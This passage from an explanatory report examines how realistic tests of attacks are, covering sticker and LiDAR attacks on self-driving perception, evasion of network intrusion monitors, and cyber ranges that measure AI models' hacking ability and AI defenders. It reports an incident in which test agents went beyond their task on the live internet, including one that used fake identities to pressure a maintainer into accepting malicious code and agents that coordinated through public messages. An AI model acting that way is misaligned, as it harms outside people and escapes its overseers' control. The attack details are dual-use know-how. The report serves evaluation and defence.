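If a fake sign fools the car in each view with probability only 0.1, it fools the car at least once with probability

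1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The hiding attack is nine times as likely to succeed in a single view, but the fake sign is almost twice as likely to succeed against the whole system. Real views aren't independent, since glare that affects one frame usually affects the next. If each attack either succeeded in all ten views or failed in all ten, the probabilities would stay at 0.9 for the hiding attack and 0.1 for the fake sign. The true values probably lie between these and the values for independent views.

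Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general measure. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If an attack succeeds in stretch i with probability fᵢ, then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

a fake sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

The number of stretches is m = d / (v × s), where d is the distance from which the car can recognise the sign, v is the car's speed and s is the time it takes to store a sign. The measure was applied to printed stop-sign attacks filmed outdoors and averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The attacks looked much weaker by this measure, even with white-box access to the model.

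| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in practically every frame from beyond 20 metres but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and that one weak stretch is enough to lower the estimate sharply. This strict measure counts the attack as a failure even though a warning that appears in that stretch comes too late for the driver to stop, since a car at 30 mph covers 5 metres in under half a second. The estimates in the table may therefore understate the danger.

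The car-park test may also have been too hard on the attacker. If a car recognises a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to store it, the formula gives about 27 half-second stretches at 5 mph, but only four to five at 30 mph. A hiding attack that failed in the car park would therefore have far fewer chances to fail on a street. Memory can't fully explain the failures, though, because C1 showed no evidence of it and still resisted all six of its combinations.

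For fake signs, the estimates go the other way. The hiding version of SIB has a higher success rate per frame than the fake-sign version. But with stickers computed on one model and tried on others, Wang and colleagues estimate that the fake sign would succeed 64.2 percent of the time against a car with memory, and the hiding attack 12.4 percent. They didn't try fake signs on the four cars, so this remains a prediction. Attack methods have since improved. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to design fake signs that people find inconspicuous. It reports an average success rate of 83.3 percent across different distances, angles and lighting conditions, and even a much lower rate could be enough against a car with memory.

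### Lasers against a car at 60 km/h

The sign tests made a feared attack look less dangerous, but more realistic testing can also make an attack look more dangerous. Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker fires another laser at the sensor to add false echoes or drown out real ones.

There were good reasons to doubt that LiDAR spoofing would work on a road. In the indoor experiments in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replaying laser pulses alone never created a false obstacle in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. A real car returns many more points, over a wider angle, than the attackers' laser could produce. Later attacks were more successful, but *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato,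 Suzuki and colleagues, found no earlier demonstration on a target moving faster than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away.

Aiming was a large part of the problem. At 100 metres, an error of one degree misses the sensor by about 1.7 metres, and the ordinary camera that earlier attackers used couldn't pick out the sensor from even 10 metres. Sato and colleagues used an infrared camera, which detects the sensor's own laser light. They also mounted their equipment on a motor accurate to less than a tenth of a degree and widened the attacking beam. The core system cost $2,300. A signal generator, power supplies and a laptop added $11,400, but they think a device costing a few hundred dollars could replace the $6,700 generator. The whole kit would then cost about $7,400, within the $10,000 that RAND budgets for a lone professional attacker, though designing it took expert skill.

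The team tested the system on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attackers tried to erase the pedestrian from the sensor's data, starting from about 110 metres away. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for two sensors, alongside how often the detection software found the pedestrian without an attack.

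| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: found without attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | Hesai AT128: found without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

With the Livox sensor, the attack hid a pedestrian whom the software would otherwise have detected until the car was 20 metres away. That is the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting the distance travelled while the driver reacts. Driving faster didn't make the attack less effective.

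The Hesai sensor is harder to fool because it varies the timing of its pulses to recognise its own echoes. Sato and colleagues got around this by firing much faster, but only while the sensor was scanning the pedestrian, so that their laser didn't overheat. The attack clearly worked beyond 50 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, however, the software also missed the pedestrian about half the time in comparison runs without the attack. Without those runs, a reader could mistake the attack's 50 percent success rate at that range for evidence that it had an effect.

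In a separate test, Sato and colleagues let Autoware, an open-source driving program, control a vehicle. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. When the researchers erased the inflatable car from the LiDAR data, the vehicle drove into it at 5 km/h. They also made the vehicle, travelling at 15 km/h, stop for a wall that didn't exist. Faking the wall requires predicting where the sensor will scan next, which many newer sensors prevent by randomising their timing.

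Better equipment did restore this threat, at least against the sensor and the detection software. The study did not show that a self-driving car would crash at 60 km/h, because a human drove the fast runs and the self-driving runs were slow. A commercial robotaxi might also check the LiDAR data against its cameras and radar, or notice the interference. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, traces how erasing an object could lead to a collision. The attacker must keep up the interference almost continuously, and the car must rely on LiDAR more than on its other sensors. The threat is still developing, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a spoofing attack intended to work regardless of the surroundings.

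### Traffic that still has to work

Attacks on software have to work within the rules that files and networks follow, just as physical attacks have to work in the physical world. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) examines programs that monitor a network and raise an alarm when traffic looks hostile. These programs receive data in small units called packets and compute features from them, which the model uses to make its decision. A feature-space attack edits the features directly. A problem-space attack changes the packets, or the file in the case of malware, and lets the program compute the features. Outsiders normally can't reach the features, but most researchers studying these attacks edit them anyway.

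Many edits to the features produce values that no real traffic could have. A packet can't have a negative length, and a yes-or-no flag can't take a value in between. An attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. Some features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. Even a possible edit may be useless. The receiving machine discards a packet if its header was changed carelessly, and changing the packet's contents may break the malicious command inside. Edited files must also stay valid and keep working, as in the attack on Gmail's file sorter.

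Some attacks do respect these limits, but elShehaby and Matrawy find a practical problem with each. In 2024, Apruzzese and colleagues added between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets and corrected the checksums to keep the traffic valid. Any attacker with an infected machine could do this, but without feedback they can't tell whether the padding helps, and it sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect. Debicha and colleagues changed the duration, packet count and byte count of traffic from a network of infected machines. They computed the changes on a substitute model, but assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

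An attacker's knowledge can also go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy trained three types of model on a 2018 collection of traffic, retrained them daily and attacked them with full knowledge of the model. Attacks using that day's knowledge severely reduced the models' accuracy, but attacks using day-old knowledge left it above 90 percent. The experiment covered only three days, and the attacks edited features, so it doesn't measure how often real traffic would get through. Even accuracy above 90 percent may not be enough, because an intruder may need only one connection to pass unnoticed. Still, the result gives testers a reason to record how old the attacker's information is.

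Feature-space tests can still be useful as upper-bound tests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reports attacks on about 2,200 model designs, in which the attacker knew everything and could edit any feature. Its threat model is "intentionally generous", on the reasoning that a design that withstands these attacks should do better against real attackers. That doesn't necessarily follow, because although the test doesn't require the traffic to work, it caps the size of each change, and real attackers have no such cap.

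### A plan for the test

A carmaker testing whether a sticker could make its cars miss a stop sign would structure its plan the same way as a company testing whether altered network traffic could get past its monitor.

| | Sticker on a stop sign | Altered network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions to vary | Distance, angle, speed, light, weather, print quality and car model | Network load, software version and age of the attacker's information |
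| Access to record | How close the attacker must get, and whether they need a ladder or time with the same model of car | Which machines the attacker controls, and whether they can see the alarms |
| Time to record | Minutes spent at the sign, and days before the sticker fades or someone removes it | Hours of preparation, and days before retraining defeats the attack |
| Comparison run | The same approach to a clean sign | The same attack without the alterations |
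| Outcome to measure | Whether the car stops in time | Whether the attack does its damage without raising an alarm |

Testers can save money by first using a public model and filmed approaches to discard weak stickers and find the distances at which the others fail. They should then spend their driving time on a few strong stickers, at the speeds cars travel on that kind of road. A tester acting as the attacker should put each sticker on the sign while a colleague times it, since a sticker that takes 20 minutes and a ladder is a different attack from one that takes ten seconds. Having to reach the sign in person also affects the finding's severity score.

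The number of runs needed depends on what the carmaker wants to rule out. If an attack fails in 30 out of 30 independent runs, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it works less than about 10 percent of the time. After three failures in three runs, that limit is 63 percent. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs of each sign, and decided against doing 30 because the light would have changed too much during the day. A tester with fewer stickers to test could spread the runs over several days at the same hour and measure the light each time, then repeat some of them at dusk and in rain.

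## Building a test network that resembles a real one

Few companies would let an experimental AI model attack the network that runs their business. People who test how well models can hack therefore rely mostly on substitutes, which range from small puzzles to whole simulated companies.

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzle | Get a hidden piece of text out of one small system | Choosing a target and linking one step to the next |
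| Known flaw in real software | Write code that takes advantage of a flaw someone has already described | Finding the flaw, and the network around the software |
| Current software with no planted flaw | Reach a set goal, such as running code on a server, through any flaw it can find | The network around the software and the people who run it |
| Simulated network | Get from a starting machine to a valuable one by way of others | Real users, and usually defenders |
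| Live network | Find weaknesses in systems that people are using | Freedom to do damage, and the chance to repeat the test under the same conditions |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 hacking puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges. The easiest suit a data analyst, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed expert puzzles 73 percent of the time.

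Puzzles are cheap and easy to score, but each one tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. It is hard to get from a puzzle score to the chance of completing such a chain. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, that each is as hard as an expert puzzle, and that the model gets one try at each. A model that solves 73 percent of such puzzles would complete the attack with probability

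0.73³² ≈ 0.00004,

or about once in 24,000 attempts. Yet Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts, presumably because most of the steps were easier than an expert puzzle and the model could try again when one failed. Puzzle scores can also rank models differently. GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 whose parameters anyone can download, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the puzzles, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than puzzles.

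### Old flaws and recent ones

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in real software and asks for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. This is closer to what criminals do, but once a flaw is public, people write about it and some publish exploits. A model may have read this material in training, so its score may partly reflect memory, a problem researchers call contamination.

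OpenAI was concerned about this and built a second version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores on both versions. The models took the original test with their production safeguards off.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

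GPT-6 Astra failed on the recent flaws more often than it succeeded, although its score on the original test suggests it can exploit practically any known flaw. It scored 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the original test's old flaws, but seven times as high on the recent ones. Because no model can score above 100 percent, a test that has become too easy understates how much a new model has improved.

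Contamination probably explains only part of the drop, since the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. A tester could check by sorting the flaws by date and comparing a model's scores on flaws from before and after its training data ends. If the score falls sharply at that point, memory is the likely cause, while a gradual decline suggests that flaws have been getting harder to exploit. The dates also matter when comparing models, because a model whose training data ends later may have read about flaws that the older model could not have known about.

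Memorised exploits can still do harm because many organisations are slow to install security updates. A criminal attacking one of them doesn't care whether the model worked out an exploit or remembered it. The original score is therefore a fair guide to the danger for a company with old, unpatched software of the kinds in the test, but not for one that updates promptly.

Results vary widely even among tests based on known flaws. On ExploitGym, another such test, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3 percent. A model may also exploit flaws that the test wasn't built on. While working on the recent set, GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days.

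### Current software with no planted flaw

FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the company Irregular, avoids much of the contamination problem by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that a tester can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route in advance. Some challenges may require the model to discover a new flaw, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

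| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones. Irregular had to predict the difficulty, and its predictions evidently don't match what these models find difficult, so the labels are weak evidence of how skilled an attacker each model resembles.

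Failures are also harder to interpret than in a puzzle, where a designer has planted a flaw and a model that doesn't find it has missed something. If nobody planted a flaw, an unsolved challenge may be one that nobody could solve. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the elite challenges, which is reassuring, but that result doesn't show whether it came close.

One of the successes shows how much a single setting can matter. A web browser runs code from every page that its user visits. To limit the damage a malicious page can do, the browser runs this code in a restricted process, called a sandbox, which keeps it away from the user's files and other programs. GPT-6 Astra found an unknown flaw in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, and used it to run code of its own inside the process. Irregular's configuration had the sandbox disabled. On an ordinary computer, the attacker's code would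 still have been confined, and the attacker would have needed another flaw to get out. The chance of taking over the computer is

chance of running code in the process × chance of then escaping the sandbox.

Irregular's test provides evidence only about the first factor. Irregular states that a complete attack would require a sandbox escape, so treating the exploit as a complete takeover of the browser would wrongly set the second factor to 1.

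Two other zero-days from the same test have quite different consequences, but a count of "zero-days found" would give all three the same weight. One was in a widely used database system, including its latest release, and let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it. The attacker could then access the data available to that server program without a second flaw. The other let a phone app alter or delete text messages, but only if the user had already allowed the app to read them.

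Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments the model used unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. These statements could both be true if the code stayed inside the browser's sandbox, so a report on a browser exploit should specify where the code ran.

### The Last Ones

A simulated network tests the steps of an attack together. The Last Ones, one such network, has about 20 machines across four subnets, or separate sections. An attacker who exploits its whole chain of planted vulnerabilities gains control of the entire network.

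Because the designers know the steps, they can measure partial progress. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test, completed 16. These counts are much more informative than giving a zero to every model that fails to finish. But they don't show why a model stopped. AISI notes that a model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may be unable to keep a long plan going.

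A chain can also prevent testers from measuring a later step if the model gets stuck on an earlier one. AISI built another range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on the computers that control industrial machinery. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-style part of the network and failed to complete the range, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack machinery. Testers could avoid this by starting some runs partway along the chain.

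A larger drawback of planting an attack route is that it guarantees the network has a way in, through weaknesses the designers thought of. Such a network may reasonably imitate a small company with poor security, but testing on it can't establish whether a model could get into a network whose owners had already looked for such weaknesses and removed them.

### Zero Energy

AISI built the Zero Energy range to test whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path that nobody planted, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design.

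The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) has three separate directories of accounts and permissions, for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators must use a dedicated machine for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the computers. The model starts on a machine loaded with hacking tools and connected to the network, but has no password for any of the company's accounts. Its goal is to recover the scrambled form, or hash, of the main administrator's password for the research division, which an attacker can use to take control of that division's Windows systems. The testers gave the model no other guidance.

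| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need to pass.

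GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative than an unsolved FrontierCyber challenge, because the other models got in, which proved that it was possible. AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The two successful models got in partly by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. One reason may be that this range had no planted route. A model that can finish a range with standard techniques doesn't need to invent new ones.

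### Which departures from reality inflate the result

Zero Energy differs from a real company's network in many ways, and only some of them make the attack look more dangerous than it is. Whether a difference matters also depends on which attacker and victim the reader has in mind.

| Departure | Effect on the result | When it makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Inflates | The attacker has a model without safeguards |
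| Nobody responded to alerts | Inflates | The victim has nobody watching |
| A setup error gave access to internal systems | Inflates | The attacker is already inside the network |
| Some Windows protections for passwords were off | Probably inflates | The victim doesn't use them either |
| Security updates stopped before September 2026 | Probably inflates | The victim is slow to update |
| Recovering one password hash counted as success | Inflates | The attacker wants only control of accounts |
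| The network was small | Could go either way | The victim is small too |
| There were no cloud services, real users or old systems | Could go either way | The victim has few of these |
| The models had no internet access | Deflates | The attack needs nothing from outside |
| The models had no human help and a limited budget | Deflates | The attacker is equally limited |

Safeguards matter most when the concern is ordinary users of the public model. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker on the public service would have to get past those refusals repeatedly over a long attack without losing the account. Safeguards matter much less when the attacker can download a model and remove them. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones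 at hacking. If that gap holds, testing with safeguards removed will become realistic during 2027, although AISI warns that downloadable models may not reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

The setup error, in a router, let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into a machine that faces the outside world. AISI therefore treats the models as having started from "assumed compromise", where the attacker already has a foothold in the network. The result is weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but good evidence about what can happen after an employee's laptop is infected, since the models still had no passwords. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

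The effect of the missing Windows protections is harder to judge. AISI turned them off because they worked badly inside the simulated machines. One of them guards password hashes held in a computer's memory, and the goal was to recover a password hash. How much easier the attack became without these protections depends on the route a model took. The software was also at least ten weeks out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra was tested from 10 to 13 November, though many real companies are further behind.

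The range's small network gave an attacker fewer machines to search, but also fewer mistakes to find. Large companies accumulate forgotten servers, old accounts and staff who reuse passwords, all of which help intruders, and Zero Energy had none of these. The range also ran entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI acknowledges is "unusual today", when most organisations rely on cloud services for tasks such as logging in. Results from the range may not carry over to those services.

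The experiment supports the claim that someone with a safeguard-free version of GPT-6.2 Astra and a foothold in a small, carefully designed, unmonitored network could probably take over the network's most sensitive accounts. Computing would cost well under the $1,000 budget for an amateur in the RAND report on model theft. An amateur's main difficulty would be getting the safeguard-free model.

The result more strongly supports OpenAI's risk rating, because that rating concerns capability. OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI says its findings support this rating for both successful models. The definition doesn't require the attacker to start outside the network or avoid detection, so the setup error and the lack of defenders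 matter less. A sceptic could still dispute whether a network with some of its password protections turned off is "hardened".

### Agents and professionals on a live network

Any large working network has the clutter that Zero Energy lacks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a contest in which human professionals and AI agents looked for weaknesses in the same live systems on a university's network. One of the agents was ARTEMIS, a harness that the researchers built for this kind of work and later released to the public. It performed well compared with the professionals, at a fraction of the cost.

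The comparison with people is valuable in itself, because an attack rate on a simulated network is hard to interpret without knowing how a competent person would do. AISI's 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is only an estimate, whereas here the professionals faced the same machines as the agents, including whatever flaws had built up over years of use.

However, the test was less realistic than its setting suggests in two ways. Each participant had up to 10 hours of active work over four days of access, whereas most professional tests last one or two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is between an eighth and a quarter of the usual time. The short test may have favoured the agents, since people need time to learn an unfamiliar network, but the agents might also have found more in a longer one. The university's IT staff also knew about the test, and they manually approved actions that their security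 systems flagged and that they would normally have blocked. When defenders do this, a live network is no better than a range for learning whether an attacker would be caught.

The researchers also had too few participants to test statistically whether the agents or the people were better. More runs wouldn't easily solve this, because a university has to fix a serious flaw once it learns about it, so the next participant faces a different network. The researchers propose building copies of the environment that others can run repeatedly. Testers would then be using simulations again, but ones modeled on a real network.

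### When a test reaches real people

Testers can make a range more realistic by connecting it to the internet, where real attackers get tools and information. AISI did this routinely until July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two ranges. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers for approval. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended more on an alert person than on any technical barrier.

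AISI counted 19 actions in which an agent went beyond its task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates aren't safe to generalise because the agents could affect each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

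If one run can help the next, the success count can also be misleading, because ten successes may be one discovery that nine other agents copied. And if an agent gets the answer from outside the range, a scorer who checks only the answer will record a successful hack of a network the agent never broke into.

The agents had not escaped from anything, since AISI had given them internet access on purpose and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. It identifies several causes:

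- The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently and kept looking for other routes when one failed.
- An error in the instructions for some runs led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond it. This isn't a full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outside people alone. With earlier models, AISI had not thought it clearly necessary.
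- AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had made three changes and was able to resume most of its testing. It restricts what agents can reach on the internet, and staff now have to justify any access. It monitors tests while they run to try to block actions that go out of bounds. It also reviews each test's design on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and checks that the intended route works.

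*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems in security tests during the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task stays within its limits. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Testers can't rely on that improvement carrying over to the next model or a different task, and AISI advises that containment shouldn't depend on a model staying within its limits.

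Containment makes a test less realistic. Real intruders deceive employees and tamper with software that their victims download, so a test network that rules out both will understate what an attacker could do. Testers can recover some realism by including in the network a copy of a software library, a simulated help desk, and invented employees who read and answer messages. They would then have to check that the invented employees are about as easy to fool as real ones.

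### Judging a range

Anyone who reads a report on a cyber range can put these questions to it.

1. **Where did the attacker start?** A model that began with a foothold or a working password hasn't shown that it can break in.
2. **Did the designers plant a route?** If they did, success shows that the model can find weaknesses of familiar kinds. If they didn't, failure means little until somebody else gets through.
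3. **Could the model have read about the flaws or the range in training?** Compare the date of the flaws with the end of the training data.
4. **Which protections were missing or switched off?** Count each one as an extra step for a real attacker, as with the browser sandbox.
5. **Was anyone watching, and could they intervene?** Security software that raises alarms nobody answers is only part of a defence.
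6. **In what form did the model run?** If its safeguards were off, name an attacker who could get it in that form.
7. **How does the network differ from the one at risk?** Look at its size, the age of its software, its use of cloud services and whether it has users who make mistakes.
8. **What counted as success?** Work out what the attacker would still have to do before anyone suffered harm.
9. **Did each run start afresh?** Ask how many runs ended early, and whether an agent could have left anything behind for the next.
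10. **What could the model reach outside the range?** Find out who would have noticed if it had, and how quickly they could have stopped it.

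## Including detection and response in the test

Most of the simulated networks in the previous section let an attacker act conspicuously without consequence. On Zero Energy, for instance, nobody responded to the alarms. Outside a test, attracting attention usually hinders an attacker. A bank declines suspicious payments and freezes the account after the third. A chat service blocks a prompt, perhaps because it looks unlike anything a person would type, and bans an account that keeps sending such prompts. A security team that sees an alert can disconnect an infected laptop from the network. A driver who notices a sticker on a stop sign can still brake, even if the car's software misses the sign.

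### The chance of finishing unseen

Small risks of detection add up over a long attack. As an illustration, suppose that an attack has 32 steps, like the one on AISI's range The Last Ones, and that the defenders have the same independent chance d of detecting each step. The attacker finishes unseen with probability

(1 − d)³².

If d is 2 percent, this comes to 52 percent. If d is 5 percent, it comes to 19 percent.

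The steps of a real attack aren't independent, because monitoring software relies on rules. A rule that recognises the attacker's scanning tool will probably recognise it every time, and software without such a rule may miss every scan. Suppose that the 32 steps use only four techniques, and that the software either always catches a technique or never does. If the chance of catching each technique is 5 percent, the attacker has an 81 percent chance (0.95⁴) of finishing unseen, compared with 19 percent if the steps were independent. Dependence can also hurt the attacker, since staff who have seen one alert look harder for the next.

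Detection matters only if someone acts on it in time. If defenders stop the attack after only half of their detections, a 2 percent chance of detection at each step becomes a 1 percent chance of being stopped, and the attacker finishes 72 percent of the time. Late alerts also help less than early ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A company with a night shift would have time to interrupt such an attack, but at a company without one, an attack that started on a Friday evening could be over before staff returned on Monday.

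### The same networks with and without defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested how much defenders matter by running attacks on the same networks with and without them. The attacker was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a harness with standard hacking tools. The defender was a second AI agent that had plans of the network, the administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring system. It could change passwords, add firewall rules and isolate machines. In some runs the defender used Opus 4.6, and in others alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

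Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini. The other three work for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks and supplied two of the networks used in the study. Both companies stand to gain if customers decide they need AI defenders and simulated networks that include such defenders.

The first comparison used MHBench, an open-source range, with attacks limited to an hour. The researchers tried three ways of placing defenders:

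- at a chokepoint, with one agent on a single machine that the attacker seemed likely to pass through
- on every machine, with a separate agent protecting each one and no coordination between them
- at the centre, with one agent that had full control of all the machines.

They counted how many flags, or hidden pieces of text, the attacker captured.

| Placement | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
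|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| Chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Centre | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The chokepoint failed because the attacker could go around it. The smaller network had a second web server with the same flaw as the defended one, and the larger network had ten such servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the chokepoint defenders on the larger network with protecting 30 to 40 percent of the flags, but that figure includes ten flags that the attacker also missed when nobody was defending. The best chokepoint defender saved two of the other 20.

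The central defender cost as little as $1.31 to run on the larger network, but the defenders that stopped every attack there did so by blocking connections until no server was reachable. At a real company, customers couldn't have reached the website either. The experiment scored only captured flags, so the defenders weren't penalized for shutting everything down. A more realistic test would include simulated customers and employees and count their lost service as damage.

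The second comparison used the networks from CYBER RANGES. One imitated a technology company. The other, a military exercise, imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
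| Military | None | About 48 h, over several sessions | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

On the company network, the defender, Opus 4.6, changed the users' passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and read its logs of the defender's commands, which included an administrator's new password. The attacker used that password to take over the network.

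The smaller model did worse there, even though it noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 took about two hours. It changed no passwords. Four hours in, it turned off password logins on its own machine without first setting up another way to log in, which locked it out permanently. The attacker compromised as many machines as it had with no defender.

In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defenders reduced attacker success to 0–55 percent. The upper figure matches Opus 4.6's run on the company network, where the attacker compromised 6 machines instead of 11. The range leaves out the chokepoint results and the failure of alias2-mini, which by the same calculation left attacker success at 100 percent.

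The military result is also weaker than it looks. Without a defender, the attacker took about 48 hours to compromise 16 machines, and it compromised only three in one session of just over four hours. The fair comparison with the defended runs is therefore closer to three machines against none. As the defender, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. But alias2-mini never detected the attacker and put its firewall rules on the wrong machine; strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place, kept the attacker out.

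The attacking model's behaviour may also have made the defenders look more effective than they were. Although instructed to be stealthy, it scanned the network and guessed passwords so noisily that it was easy to detect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that a quieter attacker would probably have done better. In one run, the attacker also found the defender's instructions, including passwords, on a computer both agents were using. The researchers then gave each agent its own machine, a precaution any test of this kind needs.

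### When early detection didn't help

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same two networks, had Opus 4.6 imitate five government-linked hacking groups. Each imitation attacked each network twice, once against each defending model. On the military network, the attacker compromised no machines in nine of the ten runs. In the other, it compromised two after the defender's session had ended. On the company network, the attacker won all ten runs.

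| Group imitated | Opus 4.6 detected it after | Machines compromised | alias2-mini detected it after | Machines compromised |
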